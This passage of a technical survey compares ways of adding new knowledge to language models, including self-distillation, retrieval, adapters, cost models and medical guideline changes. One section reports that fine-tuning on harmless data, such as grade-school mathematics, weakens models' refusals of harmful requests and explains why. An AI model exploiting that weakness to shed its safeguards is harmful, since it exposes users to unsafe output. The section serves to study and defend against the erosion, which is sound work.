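Earlier updates may matter too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Conflict*, trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a series of subjects or skills. For each update, they took the change Δ in a weight matrix and computed ΔᵀΔ, which records the input directions the update responds to and how strongly. They then compared the results, A and B, for two updates:

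conflict = d²(A, B) / (tr A + tr B)

The trace, tr, adds up the strengths in all directions, and d is a measure called the Bures–Wasserstein distance. If both updates act along the same set of axes, with strengths a_i and b_i, then

d² = Σ_i (√a_i − √b_i)²

If two updates each have a strength of 4 on the first axis and 0 on the second, their conflict is 0. If the second update instead has a strength of 0 on the first axis and 4 on the second, the conflict is (4 + 4)/8, or 1.

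Conflict between pairs of updates predicted forgetting only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.48 for the size of the update. Comparing the updates with the model's accumulated changes predicted it better, at 0.59. That correlation was only 0.16 in the smallest model but 0.86 in the largest, so results from small models alone would have been misleading here. Wang and colleagues also use this comparison to decide how strongly to correct for conflict when merging updates, and report better retention than other methods that need no old data.

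However, the measure gives a conflict of zero between an update and one that exactly undoes it, because ΔᵀΔ is the same for Δ and −Δ. This is a serious limitation when facts change, since a new update may have to oppose an old one. Wang and colleagues found that comparing gradients, which does detect opposition, reveals different problems. They didn't compare their measure with the output distance from *RL's Razor*, so it isn't clear which predicts forgetting better.

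### Letting the model teach itself

On-policy training usually needs a program that can score answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, avoid this by using two versions of the same model. The teacher has the question x and a worked answer c in its prompt, and the student has only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's:

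minimize D_KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c) ) on responses written by the student

Cartridges use a similar loss, but here the student learns from its own responses, which keeps its output closer to what it would already write. Reversing the divergence gave better results in practice. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, because training became unstable when the teacher used the student's current weights.

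The test of new facts used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, after Qwen2.5-7B's knowledge cutoff. GPT-5 wrote the questions and answers. For this test, the teacher's prompt contained the article as well as the answer. Indirect questions, such as "Which countries required international humanitarian aid in 2025?", didn't mention the events.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
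|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% |
| Next-token training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

This is one of the best results for trained-in facts, and on indirect questions it nearly matches putting the article in the prompt. But these were new events, so the model had no old answer to replace. The researchers also don't report how this training affected older abilities. Their evidence on forgetting comes from three skills. MMLU in the table tests knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

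| Training | New skill | Six older tests, average | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 65.5 | 71.7 | 74.3 |
| Science, supervised | 66.2 | 53.4 | 64.6 | 35.3 |
| Science, self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.7 | 66.8 |
| Tool use, supervised | 63.2 | 56.0 | 70.2 | 49.8 |
| Tool use, self-distillation | 70.6 | 65.4 | 71.5 | 71.9 |
| Medicine, supervised | 35.5 | 60.2 | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| Medicine, self-distillation | 40.2 | 65.4 | 71.5 | 72.3 |

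Self-distillation learned more and forgot very little. It takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long, because the student model generates responses during training. It also needs a model that uses its prompt well. On the science questions, it scored lower than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points higher at 7 billion and seven points higher at 14 billion. If that trend continues, tests on small models understate the method's benefit for larger ones, which is rare.

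*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a theory of the difference. In its analysis, supervised fine-tuning removes old correct reasoning that conflicts with the new examples but keeps the rest, while self-distillation can keep both the old reasoning and the new. Keeping both is useful for reasoning, where several routes may be correct, but a developer replacing an outdated fact needs to remove the old answer.

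### Damage that knowledge tests miss

Supervised training on tool use lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, by 1.5 points and its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by 24.5 points. A developer who tested only the model's knowledge would have missed the large drop in instruction following.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the training data is harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) traces this finding to work by Qi and colleagues in 2023. Researchers usually measure it with an attack success rate:

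attack success rate = unsafe responses / harmful requests

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that a model trained to refuse starts with a rate of unsafe responses near zero, as judged by another model.

Updates can also weaken safety in newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on grade-school mathematics substantially weakened the safety of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful examples did. Filters for dangerous training data can't prevent this, because the mathematics problems contain nothing dangerous.

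*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations for why an update can weaken a model's refusals. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, where a refusal begins. Training on thousands of examples that begin with a solution could plausibly weaken that habit. Another is that refusals depend on a small share of the weights, which an update can easily disturb. *When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that harmless training disrupts the process that leads from a harmful request to a refusal, and that this also explains why developers can restore the behavior. The method in *RefusalGuard* is designed to keep the internal patterns behind refusals unchanged during training. It preserved safety much better than ordinary LoRA, with competitive mathematics scores.

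A hospital that updates a chatbot therefore has to repeat its safety tests even if the new documents are entirely innocent.

### After many updates

A one-point loss from a single update may be acceptable, but a developer who updates every month needs to know whether the losses add up. TiC-LM's monthly updates are the longest test so far, but they used only small models. Most other experiments involve only a few rounds. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT-base, a small Google model from 2018, on several language tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, yet the fully fine-tuned model had the higher final accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%.

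Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues taught one model three skills in sequence. The model kept all three when trained with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning it lost each skill once training on the next began. Three rounds is a short test, though, and repeating the method could be risky. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that repeated self-distillation can make training collapse. It also cites a study where self-distillation on mathematics lowered scores on unfamiliar problems by up to 40%, apparently because the models stopped expressing doubt as they reasoned.

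Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google, propose that a model should alternate between taking in new information and a two-stage "sleep", when it trains on text it generates itself. Their design has a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different speeds. Fast blocks pick up recent information but soon overwrite it, while slow blocks keep it longer.

Consolidation happens just before a fast block updates. The software computes the update without applying it and adds a small low-rank part, called an expert, to the next slower block. The teacher is the current model, and the student is the model with the update and the new expert. Training changes only the new expert, using distillation and a reward for continuing the teacher's text in a similar way. The software then applies the update and clears the fast block's temporary experts to make room for new information.

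The second stage, "dreaming", builds on SEAL, which rewards a model for writing training text that improves its answers. While the model writes, the software switches on a randomly chosen expert to mix in unrelated knowledge. It then keeps the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each to see which texts earn the reward.

To test factual learning, Behrouz and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia passages and then asked questions without showing the passages.

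| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| The same without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the gain came from dreaming, and SEAL alone provided most of that. The full method added two to three points. On a 2024 mathematics competition, sleep raised Qwen3-8B's score from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 76.6% for ordinary self-distillation. Without the added experts, the model scored 78.2%, so the extra capacity contributed only about one point on this test.

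In the test closest to repeated updating, models learned to translate Kalamang and then Manchu, two languages they hadn't learned in pre-training. Models that relied on their prompts alone lost most of what they had gained, while the version with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. Models using either Cartridges or supervised fine-tuning forgot at least one of the languages.

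Learning two languages is a much smaller test than learning years of news. The researchers trained the model on all 200 passages in a single run, rather than in 200 rounds, and don't report whether this harmed its other knowledge. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. The design also needs spare capacity, which the developer can reserve in advance and unlock a little at each sleep, but the tests don't show what happens when the reserve runs out.

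## Which option answers better, and what each costs

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first direct comparisons of the two methods. Retrieval consistently beat next-token training on plain text, for both familiar and unfamiliar knowledge. Training on paraphrases didn't reliably help. In a later study of Wikipedia articles, described in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026), retrieval's lead over fine-tuning was largest for less popular subjects.

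The comparison by Ovadia and colleagues is now mostly out of date because it left out most of the methods that compete with retrieval today. Rakotonirina and colleagues point out that it covered neither supervised fine-tuning nor adapters, and that the models' pre-training data probably already included its Wikipedia documents. It also predates EntiGraph and Active Reading, which both made training much more effective by varying the text more than paraphrasing does.

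### Questions about the events of 2024

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, added supervised training and used events from after the models' training cutoffs. They split Wikipedia's descriptions of 2024 events in the United States into 200-token passages. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote two questions per passage, meant to require more than one fact. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

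The table shows the percentage of questions that three models, each with 7 billion parameters, answered correctly. For retrieval, the software found 20 passages, reranked them with a second model and put the top four in the prompt.

| Model | No update | Training on plain text | Retrieval | Training on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
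| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

Supervised training beat retrieval by 13 to 16 points, but the test favored it. The researchers trained the models on questions generated by DeepSeek and tested them on questions generated by GPT-4 from the same 200-token passages. Questions about the same short passage will often cover the same facts, so the training questions probably contained many of the test answers. The trained models also had an added output layer that could only choose among the options, while the retrieval models had three examples in the prompt and no training on such questions. On QASC, a set of science questions whose facts the models may already have known, the same kind of training raised scores by 40 to 50 points, so much of the gain probably came from learning how to answer this kind of question.

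The low scores for plain text are also hard to generalize from. The researchers applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, with a learning rate of 0.00001, and the Thinking Machines Lab experiments suggest that both choices were poor. Each question also came from one short passage, so the test provides little evidence of how well a model can combine facts from different documents.

### The same documents with every method

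Rakotonirina and colleagues, at Amazon, ran a better controlled comparison in September 2026. They used five document collections: fictional patient records, long stories and articles, research papers, company earnings reports, and IBM's technical support notes. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote questions about the documents, and Qwen3-8B answered them with the document in its prompt. Every trained method learned from the same answers by distillation. LoRA scored almost 4 points higher on average with distillation than with ordinary next-token training on the answers.

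In the first test, each method received the right document, so search errors could not affect the results. Cartridges and Compaction, the two methods that shrink a document's key-value cache, halved the cache's length in this test. Scoring differs between collections, but higher is always better.

| Method | Patient records | Stories and articles | Research papers | Earnings reports | Technical support | Average |
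|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 37.5 | 43.6 | 19.2 | 2.9 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| Document in the prompt | 87.4 | 82.5 | 56.7 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 73.6 |
| Compaction | 87.7 | 82.1 | 54.8 | 66.4 | 76.0 | 73.4 |
| Cartridges | 81.1 | 78.6 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 75.8 | 70.6 |
| LoRA | 75.3 | 73.7 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 74.3 | 64.5 |
| Bottleneck adapters | 74.8 | 72.3 | 47.5 | 44.1 | 72.5 | 62.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 69.0 | 72.8 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 76.0 | 59.8 |

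The choice of method hardly mattered for technical support, where all the methods that used a document scored within four points of each other. It mattered most for earnings reports, where the model has to find exact figures in tables and calculate with them. On those questions, LoRA scored almost 18 points lower than putting the document in the prompt.

Compaction nearly matches the full document only when compression is mild. On earnings reports, its score fell from 66.4 to 19.3 when the cache shrank to a twentieth of its original size. Cartridges did much better under heavy compression, scoring 77.3 on patient records at a hundredth of the original size, compared with 46.5 for Compaction.

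### When the answer may be in several documents

A real system usually retrieves several documents in case the first is wrong. It can join their text or their Cartridges end to end. For LoRA, Rakotonirina and colleagues trained one adapter per document and averaged the adapters of the retrieved documents.

Averaging adapters lowered LoRA's scores sharply. On earnings reports, LoRA scored 34.5 with the adapter for the top search result and 4.9 when the software retrieved three chunks. On technical support, the score fell from 57.4 to 23.5. Averaging dilutes the change made by the right adapter, and the irrelevant adapters may interfere with what is left. Three other ways of merging adapters, including TIES, scored within about a point of plain averaging. A single adapter trained on all the documents did better, scoring 13.0 on earnings reports and 40.0 on technical support, but this was still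 far below LoRA's scores with the right document.

The search found the right document about 95% of the time when it returned ten chunks, so search errors explain little of this. Cartridges were the only alternative that kept up with text in the prompt. On patient records, their score rose from 70.8 with one chunk to 83.2 with ten. Overall, they beat adapters and full fine-tuning by 29 points and Compaction by 15. They needed special training, because Cartridges trained in the original way don't combine as well.

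Cartridges, large bottleneck adapters and full fine-tuning reduced the model's existing abilities. With Cartridges, the loss was mostly in coding, where the score fell by 16 points at high compression. The largest bottleneck adapters cut the score on grade-school mathematics from about 92 to about 60. Compaction and LoRA did no measurable harm. LoRA did much worse in the experiment by Pletenev and colleagues, where adding ten new facts damaged hundreds of old answers. The difference may be partly because Qwen3-8B generated its own training answers here, and these stayed close to its normal output.

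The success of Cartridges may not carry over to other models. With Gemma 3 12B and the right document, Cartridges averaged 37.3, compared with 68.9 for putting the document in the prompt, 65.2 for Compaction and 50.8 for LoRA. Cartridges also cut Gemma's score on grade-school mathematics from 88.7 to 36.1. The finding that LoRA does worse than the prompt is more reliable because the gap was wide on both models, though neither model is large by current standards.

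The results also depend on the generated training data. Each collection had 40,000 training examples with answers of at most 2,048 tokens, so the answers totaled at most about 82 million tokens. Han and colleagues used up to 700 million tokens to train models that beat retrieval on the same kind of stories. More or better text could narrow the gap between LoRA and giving the model the right document, though it probably wouldn't fix the failure of averaged adapters.

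### The cost of a correct answer

A company may accept slightly worse answers if they are much cheaper, or pay more for a system that saves its staff time. Sturm and colleagues, most of them at BMW, put accuracy and price into one figure. If a request costs G and succeeds with probability S, a user needs 1/S attempts on average, so a correct answer costs G/S. They then added V, the cost of having a person check each answer, and H, the cost of having a person find the answer without the model. R is the chance that the user tries again after a wrong answer:

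cost of a correct answer = [G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)] / [1 − R(1 − S)]

They set V at $0.10 and H at $1. Suppose users try again after half of the wrong answers. A model that costs 1 cent per request and is right half the time then costs 48 cents per correct answer. If retrieval doubles the price of a request to 2 cents but raises accuracy to 90%, a correct answer costs 18 cents.

The formula also implies a minimum accuracy. If S is below (G + V)/H, the model costs more than a person, whatever the value of R. At BMW's assumed prices, that minimum is slightly above 10%. Even so, on questions from internal quality reports full of part numbers and abbreviations, a model without retrieval cost $1.43 per correct answer, and fine-tuned models cost about as much. If checking an answer took half as long as finding it, the minimum would be above 50%.

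Retrieval cost the most to run in these tests but the least per correct answer. With retrieval, an open-weight Llama model with 70 billion parameters matched GPT-4o on questions from car manuals. However, the fine-tuning was light, with only one or two passes over 10,700 to 13,900 questions, and GPT-4o both wrote the questions and graded the answers.

A larger weakness is that the formula assumes the person checking always catches a wrong answer, so it leaves out the cost of errors that someone acts on. For a hospital, that could be the largest cost, and including it would make accuracy matter even more.

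### The price of one update

The table below shows the estimated cost of adding EntiGraph's collection of 265 articles, about 1.3 million tokens, to a model with 8 billion parameters. The estimates use the middle assumptions from earlier, $2.25 per chip-hour and 25% of peak speed, except where researchers measured the time. The cost per question is the extra cost over a question with no document.

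| Option | Training | Writing text first | Storage | Extra cost per question | Time to correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 7.2 × 10^23 operations, $1.8 million | None | 16 GB | None | Months |
| Retrieval | None | None | About 10 MB | 5,000 tokens, $0.0002 | Minutes |
| Compaction | None, but up to 4 chip-hours of processing, $10 | None | About 100 GB at half length | Using the stored cache | About a minute per article |
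| Cartridges | Up to 4 chip-hours per article, $2,400 in all | Practice conversations | About 10 GB at a twentieth of the length | Using the stored cache | Half an hour per article |
| Continued training on the articles, half replay | 1.2 × 10^17 operations, $0.30 | None | 16 GB | None | Under an hour, plus new tests |
| Full training on EntiGraph's text | 4.4 × 10^19 operations, $750 | 455 million tokens, about $160 | 16 GB | None | Days, plus new tests |
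| LoRA on the same text | 2.9 × 10^19 operations, about $500 | 455 million tokens, about $160 | 90 MB | None | Seconds to unload, days to retrain |
| Blending | 2.4 × 10^10 operations, after one of the trainings above | As for that training | 32 GB for both versions | None | As for that training |
| Editing | About 3 seconds per fact | None | 16 GB | None | Seconds, plus new tests |

Training on the original articles costs pennies, but it made the model's answers worse. Model editing is quick and cheap, but it changes individual facts and can't add the contents of a whole article. The cost figures also leave out staff time, and a company that changes the model's weights has to repeat its tests after each change.

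The figures for full training come from Yang and colleagues, who trained on EntiGraph's 455 million tokens twice. This took about 41 hours on eight H100 chips and used about 1/16,000 of the training computation in the example of pre-training on 15 trillion tokens. The run reached only about 4% of the chips' peak speed, so a more efficient setup could cut the cost from $750 to about $110.

The cost of generating the text depends heavily on which model writes it. The $160 assumes an open model with 70 billion parameters and leaves out the cost of rereading each article for every new text. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, and a test with generated questions instead of EntiGraph's texts cost more than $5,000 for 28 million tokens. EntiGraph's longer texts were much cheaper per token, but at the rate for the questions, 455 million tokens would have cost over $80,000. Yang later had an 8-billion-parameter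 model write 334 million tokens, and the model trained on them still beat the score GPT-4 got without the articles.

### When training pays for itself

Yang and colleagues suggest training when many questions share the same long documents. The company pays once to train the model on the documents, and then avoids paying to process them for every question.

By the usual rule, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations. Reading t extra tokens in a prompt takes about 2Nt, because the model only has to run forwards. After Q questions, the two costs are equal when

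6ND = 2NtQ, so Q = 3D/t

Model size cancels out of the comparison. With EntiGraph's two passes, D, the number of training tokens, is 910 million. If retrieval adds 5,000 tokens to each question, which is about one article or five chunks, its added compute equals the compute used for training after 546,000 questions.

Writing the training text moves this figure up. If a model with M parameters writes G tokens, that takes about 2MG operations, and the number of questions becomes

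Q = (3D + (M/N) G) / t

Prompt caching, which reuses a popular document's key-value cache, also raises it, while better training text lowers it. Han and colleagues estimate that a 14-billion-parameter model would need only about 133 million tokens here to match retrieval.

| Assumption | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| EntiGraph's training only | 546,000 |
| An 8-billion-parameter model also writes the text | 637,000 |
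| A 70-billion-parameter model also writes the text | 1.3 million |
| Training runs at the speed Yang and colleagues measured, reading at 25% of peak | 3.7 million |
| Caching cuts the cost of reading by 90% | 5.5 million |
| One pass over 133 million tokens, without the writing | 80,000 |

When the documents change often, each training run has less time to pay for itself. If they change enough to need a new run every month, the company needs about 18,000 questions a day to reach 546,000. If they need one every week, it needs 78,000 a day. Retraining on only the changed articles would be much cheaper, but the model might then keep some of the old answers.

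Lower accuracy can cancel the saving from training. EntiGraph's trained model gave about four more wrong answers per hundred questions than the original model with retrieval. Leaving 5,000 tokens out of each prompt saves about 2 cents per hundred questions, so if a wrong answer costs more than half a cent, training loses money at any volume of questions. The saving is larger with a more expensive model. At $2 per million input tokens, it would cover a cost of up to 24 cents per wrong answer. For most companies, the accuracy of the two options should matter far more than the price of computation.

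Preparing documents in advance can be worthwhile for speed even if it saves little money. According to Rakotonirina and colleagues, loading ten Cartridges at a twentieth of the original length takes 30 to 50 milliseconds on H200 chips, while reading the same 120,000 tokens as text takes 400 to 800. A single chip would need about two seconds to read the text even at full speed, so their figure probably assumes several chips. Ordinary prompt caching would also avoid the wait, but the full cache would take up about 18 gigabytes instead of 0.9. An adapter needs no document in memory, so its speed doesn't depend on the document's length.

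### Training and retrieval together

A company can combine training with retrieval. Yang and colleagues added the same kind of retrieval system to the original Llama 3 8B and to the version trained on EntiGraph's text, tuning the settings separately for each. The original answered 60.4% of the 4,609 questions correctly and the trained version 62.6%, a difference of about 100 questions.

Without retrieval, the same training raised the score by 16.7 points, so most of what the model learned from it was also in the retrieved passages. A stronger model would have helped more, since GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the right article in its prompt.

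In this test, the search also put the right article among its top eight results 99.6% of the time, so training had few search failures to make up for. Training could add more if the search were worse. The gain here may have come from parts of an article that the retrieved passages left out, or from a better understanding of the passages.

Other research also favors combining fine-tuning with retrieval. Rakotonirina and colleagues describe two studies that gave each document its own LoRA adapter. The first reported that merged adapters beat ordinary retrieval. The second found that they didn't consistently beat it, and that using adapters and retrieved text together worked best. Both used Wikipedia paragraphs that were probably already in the models' training data. Sturm and colleagues cite a study of agricultural questions in which fine-tuning plus retrieval also worked best. They tested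 the combination on BMW's data too, but concluded that retrieval was the most effective and cheapest way to adapt a model.

Developers can also build retrieval into pre-training. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes earlier systems that did this. RETRO matched larger models by looking facts up in a large external store, and Atlas let developers update its store without changing the model. A model trained this way can rely on the store for more of its facts.

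Adding training to retrieval doesn't reduce how much text the model reads, so only better answers can justify its cost. At the table's prices, writing EntiGraph's synthetic text and training on it costs about $910. Over 100,000 questions, a gain of 2.25 points gives 2,250 more correct answers, at about 40 cents each. Over a million questions, each additional correct answer costs about 4 cents, provided the documents don't change in the meantime.

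## New medical findings as a test case

Medicine is a useful test case for every way of updating a model. Its specialized vocabulary favors training on medical text. Medical advice is sometimes reversed, so a model may have to stop giving an answer it learned from thousands of pages. Doctors need to see the source of a recommendation, which favors retrieval. A fluent answer based on an old guideline may show no sign of being out of date and can lead to the wrong treatment.

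Medical revisions are also more complicated than a change of president. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared successive editions of clinical guidelines and collected 1,709 changes. Only 73 replaced one recommendation with another, and 75 removed one. The largest group, 541, added new advice, and many others changed a dose, a threshold or the patients a recommendation covers.

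### A drug that dropped out of a guideline

*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a treatment recommendation that was withdrawn within a year. In its April 2024 guideline, the European Association of Urology (EAU) advised doctors to consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer, which starts in the lining of the bladder or urinary tract. The advice covered patients whose cancer had spread and kept growing after platinum chemotherapy and immunotherapy. Tumors had shrunk in 27% of previously treated patients, and the US Food and Drug Administration had granted accelerated approval, which rests on early evidence. A later trial failed to confirm the benefit, the drug lost its US approval for this cancer, and the EAU removed its recommendation in March 2025.

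Suppose a doctor now asks a chatbot whether to give the drug to such a patient. A model that still gives the old answer could support it with the 27% response rate and the approval, both accurate in 2024. The patient might then suffer severe diarrhea or a dangerous drop in white blood cells, with no proven gain in survival.

Retrieval has to find the 2025 guideline and keep the 2024 one out of the prompt. That's difficult because the EAU deleted its advice instead of replacing it. The 2024 edition has a passage that directly answers the question, so it may score higher than anything in the new edition, which only recounts the drug's history. Even if the hospital has deleted the old edition from its document store, the model has to infer from that history and the missing recommendation that the drug is no longer an option.

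In continued pre-training, a few recent pages have to outweigh years of articles in favor of the drug. Replaying old medical text could work against the update, since that text may include the old recommendation, so the developer would have to filter those pages or label them with dates. The model also has to retain the 2024 advice to answer questions about past treatment, and keep what it knows about the drug's use in some breast cancers.

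A single-fact edit tied to the drug's name may also change answers about breast cancer. Yet it may have no effect when a doctor doesn't name the drug and asks only what to try after chemotherapy and immunotherapy. An editing method can replace one president's name with another, but "no longer recommended" doesn't supply a new name to insert.

### The dispute over medical models

In 2023, researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, made MediTron by continuing to train Llama 2 on clinical guidelines and articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. There was a reasonable case for such models. The best closed models were expensive and opaque, and using them meant sending patient data to another company, whereas a hospital could run an open medical model itself. The builders also reported better scores on questions from medical licensing exams and argued that a medical model was a better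 starting point for further fine-tuning.

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, questioned whether medical training explained the reported gains of medical models, because developers had often compared their models with ones of a different design. They compared seven medical language models, including two sizes of MediTron, with the general models they came from, on 13 sets of medical questions. For each model, they chose the best of up to 110 combinations of prompt format and examples. They counted one model as better than another only if the difference was statistically significant.

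With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. The smaller MediTron did significantly worse than Llama 2 on 76.9% of the question sets. BioMistral-7B was the only medical model that won more often than it lost both with and without examples, but its scores were fairly poor.

The results depended heavily on how the models were compared. With no examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9.4% of the comparisons. That figure rose to 70.5% when Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt to suit the medical model and ignored statistical uncertainty.

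However, the losses probably overstate the harm to medical knowledge. An answer in the wrong format counted as wrong, and when the researchers forced the models to reply with an answer letter, losses fell from 38.2% to 14.7%. Many of the medical models had apparently become worse at following the format. But wins didn't become more common (11.2%), so the case for medical training looks no better. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the general models had already learned from PubMed, the main source of training data for nearly all the medical models.

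An extended version of the paper, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), also tests the argument about fine-tuning. It reports that nearly all of the ten medical language models it covers failed to improve consistently on their base models, even after fine-tuning. On questions about clinical notes, the medical models did better than their base models in 26.7% of comparisons and worse in 56.7%.

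Newer medical models have done better. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (*Medmarks*, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and found that recent medical models almost always improved on their base models. Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, beat some much larger general models. Warner and colleagues see the gains as a sign of what medical post-training can do, so their results don't directly contradict those of Jeong's team, which tested continued pre-training.

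The gains may also depend on the kind of test. Warner and colleagues rank models by win rate, a weighted average of how often each model beats the others. On open-ended tasks, graded by AI judges, the medical model Baichuan-M3 had a win rate of 56.8%, compared with 51.6% for a general Qwen3 model of the same size. On tasks with checkable answers, the win rates were 59.8% for Baichuan-M3 and 60.3% for the general model.

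Retrieval can reduce the benefit of medical training. *MedMeta* (2026) tested how well models write the conclusions of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many medical studies. AI judges rated the conclusions of MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma, above Gemma's when both models worked from memory. When both worked from retrieved source material, neither the AI judges nor human experts found a significant difference.

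### Sounding expert before being expert

The case for training on medical text should be stronger in languages other than English, where specialist text is scarcer. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, reports that training small Qwen models on German medical text raised their win rate against a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to about 3.5 times its earlier level. The adapted models also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

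*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, November 2026), from the same group, examines what such wins consist of. The researchers trained eight Qwen assistants, from two generations and with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, for one pass each through 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web pages. They saved 18 versions of each model during training and merged every version with the original model by SLERP to preserve its ability to follow instructions. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took about 250 chip-hours, which would cost $380 to $750 at the earlier prices.

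Multiple-choice questions in German measured each version's medical knowledge. Each version also answered 216 open-ended requests, and GPT-5 mini judged whether its answer or the original model's was better. Doll and colleagues then fitted a curve to each set of scores:

score after x tokens = start + (final − start) × (1 − e^(−x/τ))

A smaller τ means faster progress. The score reaches 90% of its total gain when x = τ ln 10, or about 2.3τ.

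| Measure | Median tokens to reach 90% of the gain | Models with a usable curve |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge's preference | 1.7 billion | 8 of 8 |
| Change in word use | 1.9 billion | 5 of 8 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 3.5 billion | 6 of 8 |

On curves with these medians, a model trained on 1.7 billion tokens has made 90% of its gain as measured by the judge, but only about 67% of its gain in accuracy. The judge's separate ratings for helpfulness, clarity and engagement leveled off early, while those for factuality kept rising until the end. Word use also settled early. The researchers measured it without a judge, by comparing how often a model used each token before and after training.

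The likely reason is that nearly every medical page has the same tone and vocabulary, so almost any page helps a model sound like a doctor. A particular drug interaction, however, may appear on only a few of the 7.3 million pages. A developer who stops training when the judge's scores level off could therefore release a model that sounds authoritative but has learned only part of what it could have learned from the text.

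The difference in speed wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.06). Only six models had usable curves for both measures, and preference leveled off first in five of them. The median difference was 1.5 billion tokens, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 3.9 billion. The ratings and the word counts show the same pattern, which makes it more believable, but the exact figures aren't reliable.

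More training didn't reliably produce better medical answers either. On 180 German conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI test that uses checklists written by physicians, only two of the eight models scored higher than before the extra training. Those two also had the clearest gains on the multiple-choice questions.

All eight merged models matched or beat their originals' average scores on general tests. Training alone lowered the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's score in grade-school mathematics from 71.2% to 57.9%, and merging raised it to 72.2%.

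No doctor checked any of the answers, most of the test material was machine-translated, and all the models came from one family. Doll and colleagues advise against using judges' preferences alone to decide when a model is ready. They recommend adding retrieval where factual precision matters most.

### Learning a field and keeping up with it

The multiple-choice questions in the Fraunhofer study cover subjects such as anatomy and college medicine, where most answers stay the same for years. One long training run can teach a model the language and settled facts of a field, but keeping up with new findings requires an update whenever a guideline changes.

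Even specialist language isn't always a good reason for extra training. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, did worse than the general version on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms.

Medical training can also make outdated advice persist. According to *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), up to 87% of the content that models memorize during continued medical pre-training remains after fine-tuning on new medical tasks. This retention is useful for anatomy, but a recommendation that the EAU later withdraws could also remain.

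*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know current guidelines. It used 721 questions about real guideline changes, each with five options: the current recommendation, the one it replaced, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". The table shows how often models chose each kind of answer. The remaining responses were "I don't know" or invalid.

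| Model | Current | Superseded | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% |
| MedGemma 4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% |

MedGemma chose unrelated wrong answers less often than Gemma, but it chose both current and superseded recommendations more often. It seems to have more medical knowledge but no better ability to distinguish new advice from old. A newer version, MedGemma 1.5, chose the current answer only 55.4% of the time.

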